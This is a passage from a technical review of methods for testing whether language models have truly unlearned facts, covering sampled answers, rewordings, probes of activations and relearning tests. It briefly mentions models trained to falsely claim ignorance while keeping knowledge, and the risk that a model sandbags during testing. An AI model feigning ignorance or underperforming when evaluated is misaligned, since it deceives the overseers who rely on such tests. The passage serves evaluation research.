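Edits to a fact also spread less well to other ways of expressing it when the fact was common in the training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 fictional biographies, some shown ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn questions and answers about the people, but not the biographies. In one typical run, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. When the model had to complete a biography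 instead, its accuracy stayed about 20 percentage points higher for the common ones. The gap in accuracy between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models.

A similar pattern appeared with real facts in OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. For the more common facts, the model either kept answering reworded questions or stopped answering them but still recognised the right answer in a true-or-false test almost as well as before.

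Facts about a famous person are relatively easy to elicit but hard to unlearn. Prompts are more likely to miss facts about a private person, though these should be easier to unlearn once they are in the forget set.

Someone who wants a model to forget a novel may also expect it to lose what it could derive from the novel. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by unlearning a fantasy novel from Llama 3 with NPO and measuring the effect on fan fiction based on it. The model appeared to forget fan-fiction sentences less when its internal representations of them were less like those of the novel. But they had also trained the model on the fan fiction, so it could have remembered those sentences directly.

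Their larger test avoids this problem. They trained a copy of the original model on the forget set and looked for new sentences that this training made more probable, which suggests that they draw on the same knowledge. They kept the sentences whose internal representation was far from anything in the forget set, then compared how much unlearning had affected these and the original sentences. Across three models, three datasets, two unlearning methods and seven measures, the results differed noticeably in 77 of 126 comparisons (61%). In 68 of those 77, the new sentences appeared less forgotten.

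The search deliberately favours hard cases, so these figures do not estimate how much of the related knowledge survives on average. The results varied greatly by subject, with the new sentences appearing less forgotten in 38 of 42 comparisons for the novel but only 15 of 42 for biosecurity. This fits Pal and colleagues' explanation, since technical texts repeat the same terms more than a novel does.

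An unlisted fact can also allow a model to infer a listed one. Suppose a developer unlearns that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa was born in Taiwan, but the list omits the birth city. A model that retains the birth city, Taipei, can infer the country. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares removing only the target facts, removing every supporting fact that a search finds, and removing a smaller selection chosen to cut the links to the target. Prompts about the author could elicit the birth city, but probably not the other supporting fact, that Taipei is in Taiwan, which the developer would want the model to keep.

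## Testing the edited model by its outputs

To find facts that the forget set missed, a developer needs to ask the edited model questions that weren't used to build that set. Even then, the answers are hard to interpret, because a model will sometimes guess a fact it never learned, and may refuse to answer or give a wrong answer about a fact it retains.

### Questions, baselines and grading

A private person is the obvious source of test questions about themselves, since they can list facts without seeing what the model said. The developer has to keep these facts out of the forget set until the test is over. Questions about public facts can come from a reference work. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses facts from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts built largely from Wikipedia.

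*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces a question set called Lesser Known Facts. It has 100 questions whose answers the model should forget, on five topics such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and 400 questions on related topics whose answers it should keep. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 proposed the questions, and Singh and colleagues checked the answers to the first 100 by hand. They chose questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who was the first person executed at Salem. TOFU includes many yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing.

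The original model should answer the same questions before the edit, because a question it could never answer can't be used to test the edit. A reference model, such as TOFU's, should answer them too, to show how many right answers come from guessing. Without a reference model, a developer could get a rougher baseline by asking the edited model about invented people. If it answers "teacher" for a third of them, the same answer about the real person is weak evidence of a leak.

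Many benchmarks grade an answer by how much wording it shares with the correct one, which can give a false answer a higher score than a true one. For example, if the correct answer is "The capital of France is Paris", then "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5 and "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. Singh and colleagues, who give this example, used another language model to grade answers instead, and its grades agreed closely with those of human graders.

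### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests have the model choose the most probable token at every step, which produces one fixed answer per question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled 200 answers to each question instead. They gave every answer a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and defined

Leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

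This is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If answers are simply right or wrong, and c of the n sampled answers are right, the estimate for one question is

Leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose 2 of the 200 answers are right. A single answer then leaks 1% of the time, but a batch of 64 contains at least one leak 54% of the time.

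The table shows averages over the TOFU questions about 20 authors, for edits of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. An answer counted as a leak if it implied the correct answer.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
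| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

The model that never saw the authors also reached 0.622 with 128 guesses, so the NPO row does not by itself show that knowledge remained. A question from a different benchmark, based on BBC news, shows how a model can guess an answer it never learned. It asks which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model that had never read the article produced 669 within 64 attempts, presumably because numbers close to 666 are natural guesses.

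The gap between each model and the reference model is more informative. With one answer per question, the original model scored 0.119 above the reference and the NPO model 0.037 above it, so NPO seemed to have closed 69% of the gap. With 128 answers, the gaps were 0.264 and 0.123, so NPO had closed only 53%. Repeated sampling therefore exposed knowledge that a single answer missed, though much less than one would infer from the raw score of 0.745.

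Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which samples answers during unlearning and, when an answer leaks the knowledge, adds it to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is far below the reference model's 0.622, so the edited model avoids correct answers that a model with no knowledge of the authors would often guess. RULE therefore suppresses the answers well, but doesn't make the model behave as if it had never learned the facts. It also trained the model on the same TOFU questions that the test used, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would respond to other wordings.

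The sampling settings can hide a leak too. Top-p limits each step to the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. On TOFU, Leak@k rose steeply with more samples when p was 1, but hardly rose when p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that once a sample includes the first revealing token, the model gives high probability to the rest of the answer. A low p keeps that first token from appearing, so a test should use the loosest settings available to users.

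### The worst case over many wordings

Singh and colleagues vary the question instead of sampling repeated answers to the same one. They had three small language models each write five rewordings of every Lesser Known Facts question. They then asked the edited model each of the 15 rewordings twice, once on its own and once after three unrelated questions with their answers. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails all 30 times.

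They ran a similar test, with nine rewordings, on Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, using questions from RWKU about ten famous people.

| Method | Correct, original wording | Correct in at least one version |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61% | 79% |
| Gradient ascent | 41% | 69% |
| NPO | 24% | 50% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 22% |

More than a fifth of the answers came back after gradient difference appeared to have removed them all. On Lesser Known Facts, accuracy after RMU rose from 10% with one wording to 46% with the full set of rewordings. Claims of authority can also recover answers. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a question containing such a claim recovered an author's exact birthplace from a model that had scored 0.999 out of 1 on a standard TOFU measure.

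Trying several wordings also raised the original model's score on Lesser Known Facts, from 46% of questions answered in their first wording to 72% answered in at least one wording. A filter like RWKU's, applied to the first wording, would therefore have discarded many facts that the model held.

A worst-case score also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing an answer each time and the attempts are independent, it will get the answer at least once in 30 attempts 26% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, it is almost certain to guess correctly at least once. The Lesser Known Facts questions reduce this problem because their answers are names, numbers and other specific details, but there is no reference model for measuring how much guessing still contributes to the score.

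### Changing the format

All of those rewordings are still questions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested whether an edit carries over to other tasks, using facts about 200 famous people. It measured the model's probability of correctly answering a plain question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a question the model had to answer one character at a time. The table shows how much each method reduced that probability in Llama 3 8B, as a share of its original value.

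| Method | Question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

Refusal tuning used question-and-answer pairs, and its effect weakened as the task became less like that format. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary prose, so they worked about equally well on questions and fill-in-the-blank tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods mainly make particular tokens less probable. Unlearning may suppress "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth, but it doesn't make the letter A less probable when 1947 is option A in a multiple-choice question.

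Even allowing for the 25% accuracy that guessing gives on multiple choice, refusal tuning removed only about 9% of the accuracy above chance, and gradient ascent about 31%. Another reason for the difference is that multiple-choice questions include the answer, and recognising a fact is often easier than recalling it. A developer worried about the model's answers to users might therefore give multiple choice less weight, but it is a useful test of what knowledge remains in the model.

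Questions about people the model should still know are an important control. In the plain-question format, refusal tuning cut the probability of correct answers about these people by 48%, nearly as much as for the targets. Much of its apparent success therefore came from a general tendency to refuse questions.

Singh and colleagues found much less benefit from changing the format. When they added fill-in-the-blank versions and hints to their set of rewordings, only one of the six edited models did worse, by one percentage point. They had already counted the worst result across many wordings, while Ye and colleagues compared average probabilities in each format. Many rewordings may bring out most of what fill-in-the-blank questions would. Their comparison left out multiple choice and spelling, so those formats are still worth adding. Other languages are also worth adding, since *Behavioral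 Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists them among the routes that standard benchmarks mostly don't test.

### Working out the removed fact

Someone may also be able to infer a removed fact from other facts the model still gives, such as a person's country of birth from their birth city. Wei and colleagues tested this with 200 facts each for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each fact links two things, such as an architecture firm and a building it designed.

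After the edit, they used the YAGO3-10 database to propose related facts and asked the model whether each was true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options. They kept the facts that the model confirmed with enough confidence and followed the links outwards for up to three steps. Another language model, o4-mini from OpenAI, then saw only these facts and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the removed one. If r is the rating before the edit and r′ the rating after it, the effectiveness of the edit is the average of

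(r − r′)/r

A score of 1 means the edit made every target impossible to infer, and 0 means it made no difference. Wei and colleagues compared this score with one based only on the model's confidence in the target fact. In more than half of their settings, taking the related facts into account lowered the score by over 30%.

In one case, the edited model became uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Its outputs still confirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. From these two facts, the judge inferred that the firm had created Brookfield Place. This is plausible but not certain, since an architect can work for a company without designing every building it owns.

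Some of the percentage falls sound larger than they are. A drop from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% fall, but that edit had hardly worked in the first place. One of the better results came from NPO on Llama 3, where the score fell from 0.69 to 0.59 and the model gave the same answers as before to 94% of questions about neighbouring facts. Several edits with higher scores changed many more of those answers, so part of their success came from removing facts the developer might want to keep.

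Three doctoral students rated a sample of 50 targets, and their average ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. When the students and the judge disagreed, the students had often missed a path through a large set of facts, or the judge had missed an inference that took several steps.

This test takes its candidate facts from a database, so it isn't limited to what the original prompts covered. But a private person seldom has that database. They could instead list a few facts that would reveal the removed fact, such as an employer and a job title that only one employee holds.

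### Refusals, false answers and nonsense

An edited model that does not give the correct answer may refuse, reply "I don't know", give a false answer or produce nonsense. A refusal such as "I can't discuss that" does not show whether the model could answer, and the reply "I don't know" can be false.

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to reply "I don't know" to questions about WMDP's biosecurity material. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test was 71.1% before the training and 70.7% after, so the model had learned when to use the phrase but lost almost none of the knowledge.

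They also checked whether the model still refused after a follow-up asking if it was really sure it did not know. After a combination of RMU and "I don't know" training, Zephyr 7B refused 63% of questions at first, but only 26% both times. The refusals were therefore unstable, but this does not show that the model still knew the answers, because the follow-up did not ask for them and RMU had already made the model do badly on the multiple-choice test.

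Multiple-choice tests sometimes include "I don't know" as a fifth option. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model edited with NPO chose it more than 90% of the time on WMDP. As a control, Gu and colleagues changed the text of the fifth option to "I like the weather in California". The 8-billion-parameter model edited with NPO chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the weather sentence 71.1%. The model was avoiding the first four options, so its choice of "I don't know" did not indicate ignorance. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate for each text fell to just under the 20% expected by chance.

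A false answer is closer to what a model that never learned the fact would give, but a model that gives one may still retain the fact. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv, and the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. With restrictive sampling, the NPO model and the model never trained on the authors both answered "Amos Golan". With looser sampling, the NPO model produced "Moshe Ben-David" within 128 attempts, and the other model did not.

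Gu and colleagues count invented answers as a failure of honesty because they mislead users. After unlearning with RMU, for example, a model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. An earlier version of *Unlearners Can Lie*, from 2025, judged RMU the closest to honest of eight methods but found that models edited with it still struggled to say when they didn't know something.

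Honesty in this sense can conflict with making a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. If the model guesses about people it doesn't know but refuses questions about one person, the refusal reveals that someone asked for that person's data to be removed. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests for this by asking the same kinds of questions about invented authors and checking whether refusals, very short replies or garbled text distinguish the real targets from the invented authors.

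Nonsense replies are the weakest evidence that an edit removed knowledge. On WMDP, the model edited with NPO scored zero for leakage in free-form answers because its replies were gibberish. In Gu and colleagues' tests, NPO also reduced the number of general-knowledge questions that Zephyr answered correctly from 1,591 to 53. If a model can barely answer anything, its failure to give one fact doesn't show that the fact is gone. Control questions in the same format would expose this damage.

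### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a test finds no leaks. If the model leaks with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no leaks in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean about ten leaks in every 1,000 answers. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the developer would need 30,000 trials without a leak.

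The 1% limit applies to different things depending on how the developer chose the trials. If the trials were 300 answers to one question, it applies to the leak rate for that question, with that wording and those sampling settings. If they were single answers to 300 questions drawn at random from a large pool, it applies to the average leak rate over the pool. In that case, ten questions in a pool of 1,000 could leak every time, and a random draw of 300 with repeats allowed would miss all ten in about one test out of 20.

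Different wordings of a question about the same fact tend to succeed or fail together, so asking about 20 facts in 15 wordings each gives fewer than 300 independent trials. If they always do, the developer has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the leak rate is about 14%. Grading mistakes weaken the result further. If the judge misses half of all leaks, the bound from 300 independent trials doubles from about 1% to about 2%.

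The calculation also does not cover kinds of question that were not in the pool. RMU, for example, suppressed the Challenger facts in answers to nearly all direct questions but to none of the reverse ones. A developer therefore needs a separate sample and a separate bound for each kind of question that matters. All of these bounds assume that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, which would not be true if it were sandbagging.

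A low leak rate also doesn't show that the information has left the weights. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 publicly available unlearned models and found that in most of them, including some that passed standard output tests, the target knowledge was still far more accessible internally than in models that had never learned it.

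## Testing the edited model by reading its activations

A developer who has the model's weights can look for a removed fact in the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier. Gekhman and colleagues used this kind of classifier to find answers that models never gave. A probe may pick out the true answer even when the edited model refuses to answer, but its score means little without comparisons.

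### How to probe an edited model

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn where 200 people were born. For each person, the developer writes one statement naming the true city and several naming plausible false ones.

The developer runs every statement through the edited model and saves the activations at the last token, which gives one list of numbers, h, for each layer. A linear probe turns that list into a score:

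s = w · h + b

The developer trains the probe on half of the people, setting w and b so that true statements score high and false ones low. The developer then scores statements about the other half, counts how often the true city scores highest, and repeats this for every layer. No person should appear in both halves, or the probe could learn the answers from its training.

The probe could instead be trained on facts the model was meant to keep. But an edit such as RMU shifts the activations for target text, so a probe trained on unaffected text might fail because of that shift, even if the model still has the knowledge.

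| Comparison | What the developer does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Trains and tests a new probe on the model before the edit | A low score caused by a weak probe |
| Reference model | Does the same with a model that never learned the facts | A high score that comes from good guesses, such as inferring a country from a surname |
| Scrambled labels | Retrains the probe after shuffling the true and false labels | A high score that comes from chance |

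For example, suppose the probe puts the true city first for 90% of people in the original model, 60% in the edited model and 35% in the reference model. The edit has closed 30 points of the 55-point gap between the original and the reference. Without the reference, the developer might compare 60% with random guessing and conclude that much more knowledge remained.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish passages a model had memorised, such as a standard software licence, from paraphrases it had not, and tested them on passages not used to train the probes. As a control, they trained other probes to distinguish two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, the control probes were right about 80% of the time. A score of 80% on the memorised passages would therefore not have been evidence of memorisation, even though probes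 trained on scrambled labels scored only about 50%.

A score far below chance can also indicate that information remains. After one edit, a probe put every test passage in the wrong class, for an accuracy of 0%, so reversing its answers would have made them all correct. Rupa and Andy therefore report the higher of a and 1 − a, where a is the accuracy. This correction raises the score expected by chance, especially in small tests. With scrambled labels, the best corrected score across five layers of their smallest language model reached 0.929 or more in at least one run in 20.

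### What probes found in edited models

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) used trivia questions with two possible answers to probe a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Probes did as well on the edited model as on the original when the wrong answer was easy to reject, and slightly worse when it was more plausible. The harder questions are better evidence that most of the knowledge remained, because the easy ones may partly test general plausibility, and the study had no reference model to measure how much.

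In one experiment, Rupa and Andy planted nine secret texts in a small model, so they could compare it with a reference model that had never memorised them. They then trained the small model to imitate the reference model. Afterwards it had almost no chance of reciting the texts, but a probe of its activations still scored 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 on the reference model. The two models' activations still differed even though they behaved alike. The probe detected whether a text had been memorised but did not recover the text itself.

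They also applied four common unlearning methods to Pythia 70M, a very small language model. The probe's score in the last layer was 0.929 before the edits and between 0.857 and 0.929 after them. These results are weaker evidence, since scrambled labels sometimes produced scores that high.

A probe can also detect the edit instead of the fact. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that unlearning leaves traces in a model's activations, and that a simple classifier can use its outputs to tell whether a model has undergone unlearning. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, partly address this by comparing the original and edited models. If B and U are their activations for the same text, and Y is what the probe predicts, then

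I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

Only the shared part, the information present both before and after the edit, counts as residual knowledge. This leaves out information that first appears after the edit. In the reported experiments, the residual was higher for models more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the removed data. But Y records whether a text belonged to the forget set, and a probe might predict that from an author's name without any information about the author's birthplace.

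### Removing a fact or covering it up

An edit can also bury a fact under false ones. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, distinguish unlearning, which removes the connection between a person and a fact, from obfuscation, which adds false or irrelevant connections and leaves the true one in place. They argue that uncertainty can help to tell them apart. If a model gives the options in a multiple-choice question probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its uncertainty is the entropy

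H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With five options, the entropy H ranges from 0 nats, when the model puts all its probability on one option, to 1.61, when all five are equally likely. After true unlearning, H should match that of a model trained without the fact. Obfuscation should leave H lower, because it moves probability to a few decoys.

Sun and colleagues call their questions "probing questions", but they measure only the model's output probabilities, not its activations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with ten people as targets. One method, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. Their own method, DF-MCQ, has the model write 20 passages about the target, turns these into 300–400 multiple-choice questions, and trains the model to give every option the same probability.

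| Model | Correct on multiple choice | Entropy | Refusals on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 0.18 | 0% |
| WHP+ | 36.7% | 1.10 | 9.2% |
| DF-MCQ | 18.9% | 1.61 | 92.7% |

The WHP+ model still did better than the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained despite the decoys. On yes-or-no questions, it answered yes to every statement about the targets, true or false, so its perfect score on the true ones was not evidence of knowledge.

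DF-MCQ looks much better, but its training rewarded the same even spread of probability that the test measures. A model could keep the original connection and learn to spread its answers whenever the target's name appears. On prompts requiring a yes or no, the DF-MCQ model answered yes to 78% of true statements and 58–66% of false ones. The difference could come from remaining knowledge, hints in the names, or chance, since there were only 23 true statements. Probing the activations would be a natural next check. Sun and colleagues believe there is no clear boundary between unlearning and obfuscation.

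### Intermediate layers

The logit lens applies a model's last component, which computes the next token, to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn facts from training examples as a probe might.

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) used the logit lens on models edited to delete particular facts. The deleted answer was often among the most probable tokens at the middle layers but not at the last one. In one example the answer was "Spain". A model that never learned the fact might also rank a well-known country highly, so this test needs a reference model too.

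An answer can even be present in the final activations without affecting the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*. The model's last component computes token scores from the final activations h as Wh + b, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. If moving h in some direction raises every score equally, the model can carry information in that direction without changing the output.

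One study looked for information left in edited models' activations by training a new output component for each layer on 80% of the forget set and having it answer questions from the other 20%. For a question about a news story, the model edited with NPO said that the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2004, but the new component for a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, most edited models leaked more through these components than through their own outputs. However, the main comparison was with the original models, not with models that had never seen the facts. An output component also has many more parameters than an ordinary probe, so some correct answers may come from patterns it learned during its own training.

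Changing an edited model's activations can show whether the model can use the knowledge that remains. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations. The vector was derived from authors the model was meant to remember, so that it wouldn't put the removed facts back. Adding it in the middle and later layers restored over half of the lost performance on the English forget set and some of the lost performance in other languages. This is stronger evidence than a probe's score because the model itself produced the answers.

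### The weights themselves

Researchers have also developed a test for traces of particular concepts in the weights (Hong, Yu and colleagues, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, 2025). *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes restoring an edited model's original activations or weights one layer at a time to find which changes made it seem to forget.

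Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to read directly. Each had two layers and learned to recognise several clauses, which are sets of inputs that must all be on. They made the networks stop recognising one clause, then measured how far the weights that encoded it had turned, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

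After gradient ascent, the distance for the weights that detect clauses rounded to 0.000, so the clause's encoding was almost unchanged even though the network had stopped recognising it. Training a new network on the old one's answers, without the sensitive data, gave a distance of 1.013. Researchers can't yet read a large language model this way, so the experiment shows only that an edit can suppress knowledge with a tiny change to the weights.

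### How sensitive the weights are to the target text

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how an edit changes the weights' sensitivity to different kinds of text. Their measure, CoFi, uses gradients rather than activations. For each weight θᵢ and a set of texts C, it calculates

Fᵢ(C) = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the loss on a text. A high value means that a small change in that weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts the text. The CoFi shift compares all these values before and after the edit:

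shift = 100% × ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

The shift is calculated for the target text, for related text the model should keep, and for general text. On Llama 3.1 8B and the WMDP benchmark, RMU produced shifts of 7.05% on the hazardous target text, 6.04% on related biology and computing text, and 0.24% on general text, so it affected the related text almost as much as the target. DPO, a method closely related to NPO, produced a shift of 17.8% on related text and 7.6% on the target, although accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%.

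They then trained 11 of the edited models further and measured how much of the target knowledge came back. Models with a larger CoFi shift on the target text tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.030). One might instead have expected a larger internal change to mean more thorough removal.

The correlation is probably weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the edits had hardly changed the model, so there was almost nothing to recover, and they account for much of the pattern. Three others had damaged the model so badly that it recovered little. All 11 edited models were versions of one model, tested on one benchmark. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large shift does not guarantee lasting removal, because it could equally reflect suppression or a change in how the model expresses the knowledge.

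### When a probe and the model disagree

A successful probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In one layer of Pythia 70M, Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe relied on. The probe's advantage over the paraphrase control in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised texts almost as well as before, with the average probability per token falling by at most 11%.

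*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows a similar problem in image classifiers. Some edited networks never identified the deleted class, but a linear probe on their activations could still recognise it. A probe might recognise cars even in a network that had never seen one, if the network had learned about wheels and windows from other vehicles. The study therefore also probed retrained networks, and it calls linear probing a "useful sanity check" rather than a complete test.

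A model may still hold information that a probe fails to find. After applying an early version of RMU, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the rest. The probes scored only slightly above chance in every layer, and the researchers concluded that the edit had done more than hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that suitable prompts can still draw the knowledge out of RMU-edited models, and they recovered most of it by training the models further. RMU disrupts the activations for hazardous text, so a probe can fail even if the weights still hold the information.

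The result also depends on the kind of probe. In tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model edited with RMU did worse on multiple-choice WMDP questions than one edited with NPO, but leaked more when a trained output component wrote full answers. Rupa and Andy trained a model to defeat linear probes. In one middle layer, a new linear probe then scored 0.548, but the best of their more flexible classifiers scored 0.789. A developer who trains a model against one kind of probe therefore needs a different kind to test it.

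All of these tests require access to the model's internals, which people using a model through a company's website or programming interface seldom have. They also require someone to know what to look for. A probe trained on birthplaces can rank Taipei above Osaka for a person whose birthplace is missing from the forget set, but only if the developer thinks to test that person's birthplace and includes Taipei among the candidates. The logit lens can produce candidates without such a list, but the developer still has to supply the question. If the model also contains the person's medical history, even a perfect set of birthplace probes will not reveal it.

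## Testing the edited model by training it again

A developer who suspects that an edit only hid a fact can train the edited model a little further and see whether the fact comes back. This relearning test changes the weights, so it can bring out knowledge that questions and probes miss. However, a fact that returns is hard to interpret. If the new training text mentions a person's birthplace, for example, the model may have learned it from that text.

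Some researchers measure how quickly an edited model relearns the removed facts, reasoning that a model that relearns them in a few steps probably never lost them. Deeb and Roger object that this approach lacks a reliable baseline. Nobody knows how many steps a model would need if it had lost the facts, and some edits slow further training without removing anything.

### Training on some facts and testing others

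Deeb and Roger published a solution in 2024. The developer takes facts that reveal nothing about one another, splits them at random into two groups, T and V, and makes the model unlearn both. The developer then trains the edited model on T and tests it on V. Suppose the facts are the birth years of 100 unrelated people, with 80 in T and 20 in V. Learning the 80 doesn't help the model guess the other 20, so if it gets those right after training on T, the information must still have been in its weights.

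Training on T can bring back V because an edit may teach a model a general habit, such as avoiding the right answer to a certain kind of question. If so, training on T undoes the habit for V as well.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts. One contained major events of the 20th century and their years, another came from a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, and a third was a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that shared information. Llama 3 8B, the model in their main experiments, had learned these three sets in its original training. The fourth set was random birth years for invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. They divided each set into five parts of 157 facts and used four parts (628 facts) as T and one as V. They ran each test twice, with a different part as V each time.

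They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on false answers. The edits used plain prose, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. The main results include only edits that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

After training on T, every edited model recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts from its original training. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, training on T brought back most of the event years.

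The results differed for the invented birth years, where recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which also use fine-tuning to teach the facts. An edit that works on those facts may fail on what a model learned about a real person in its original training.

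To check that the test could detect knowledge known to be present, the researchers taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half still held the information. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and training on T quickly raised it to 83%.

### Recovery rate and guessing

The 88% figure is a recovery rate, defined as

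R = (edited model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same training)

The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format can improve its score too. Suppose that after this training, the original model answers 80% of V correctly and the edited model answers 70%. The recovery rate is 70/80, or 87.5%.

With four choices per question, however, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. It is therefore more informative to subtract the guessing rate, g, from both scores:

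R′ = (edited − g)/(original − g)

In the example, R′ is 45/55, or 82%, and a model with none of the information would score 0. The correction lowers low rates much more than high ones. If the original model answered nearly all the birth-year questions, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what guessing alone would produce. Gradient difference and training on false answers may therefore have removed most of that information.

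The size of V also limits precision. With 157 facts and two runs, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is at most about 5.5 percentage points.

A high score on V shows that the edit did not remove the facts, but a low score doesn't show that it did, because, as Deeb and Roger point out, an edit might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Training on T would then not recover the facts in V. The design also does not suit skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

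### Why a reference model needs the same training

The design depends on T revealing nothing about V, which is hard to ensure. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. The model, Phi-1.5, came out before TOFU, so it could not have known the answers. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions still significantly improved its accuracy on the rest. The questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess, even though each author's life was supposedly independent of the others.

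An edited model could improve in the same way, and a developer would mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge. To avoid this, the developer can give the same training to a reference model that never learned the facts, and use its score on V as g. Deeb and Roger did this for the invented birth years. Their best score from a model that had never seen them was 31.2%, close enough to 25% that chance and the selection of the best run could explain the difference.

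*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison as its main measure, but for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler models that represent facts as links between points. The edited model and a retrained reference model receive the same further training, which includes none of the forgotten facts. Recovery counts as a leak only to the extent that the edited model recovers more than the reference does.

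The comparison can also expose differences between models that behave alike. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took a model with a particular ability and trained it to behave like a model that never had that ability. With further training, the first model still regained the ability faster than the second learned it.

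If no reference model exists, an older model released before the facts existed could take its place, as Phi-1.5 did for TOFU. Questions about invented people are again a weaker substitute, if the developer asks them after the retraining.

### Relearning from harmless text

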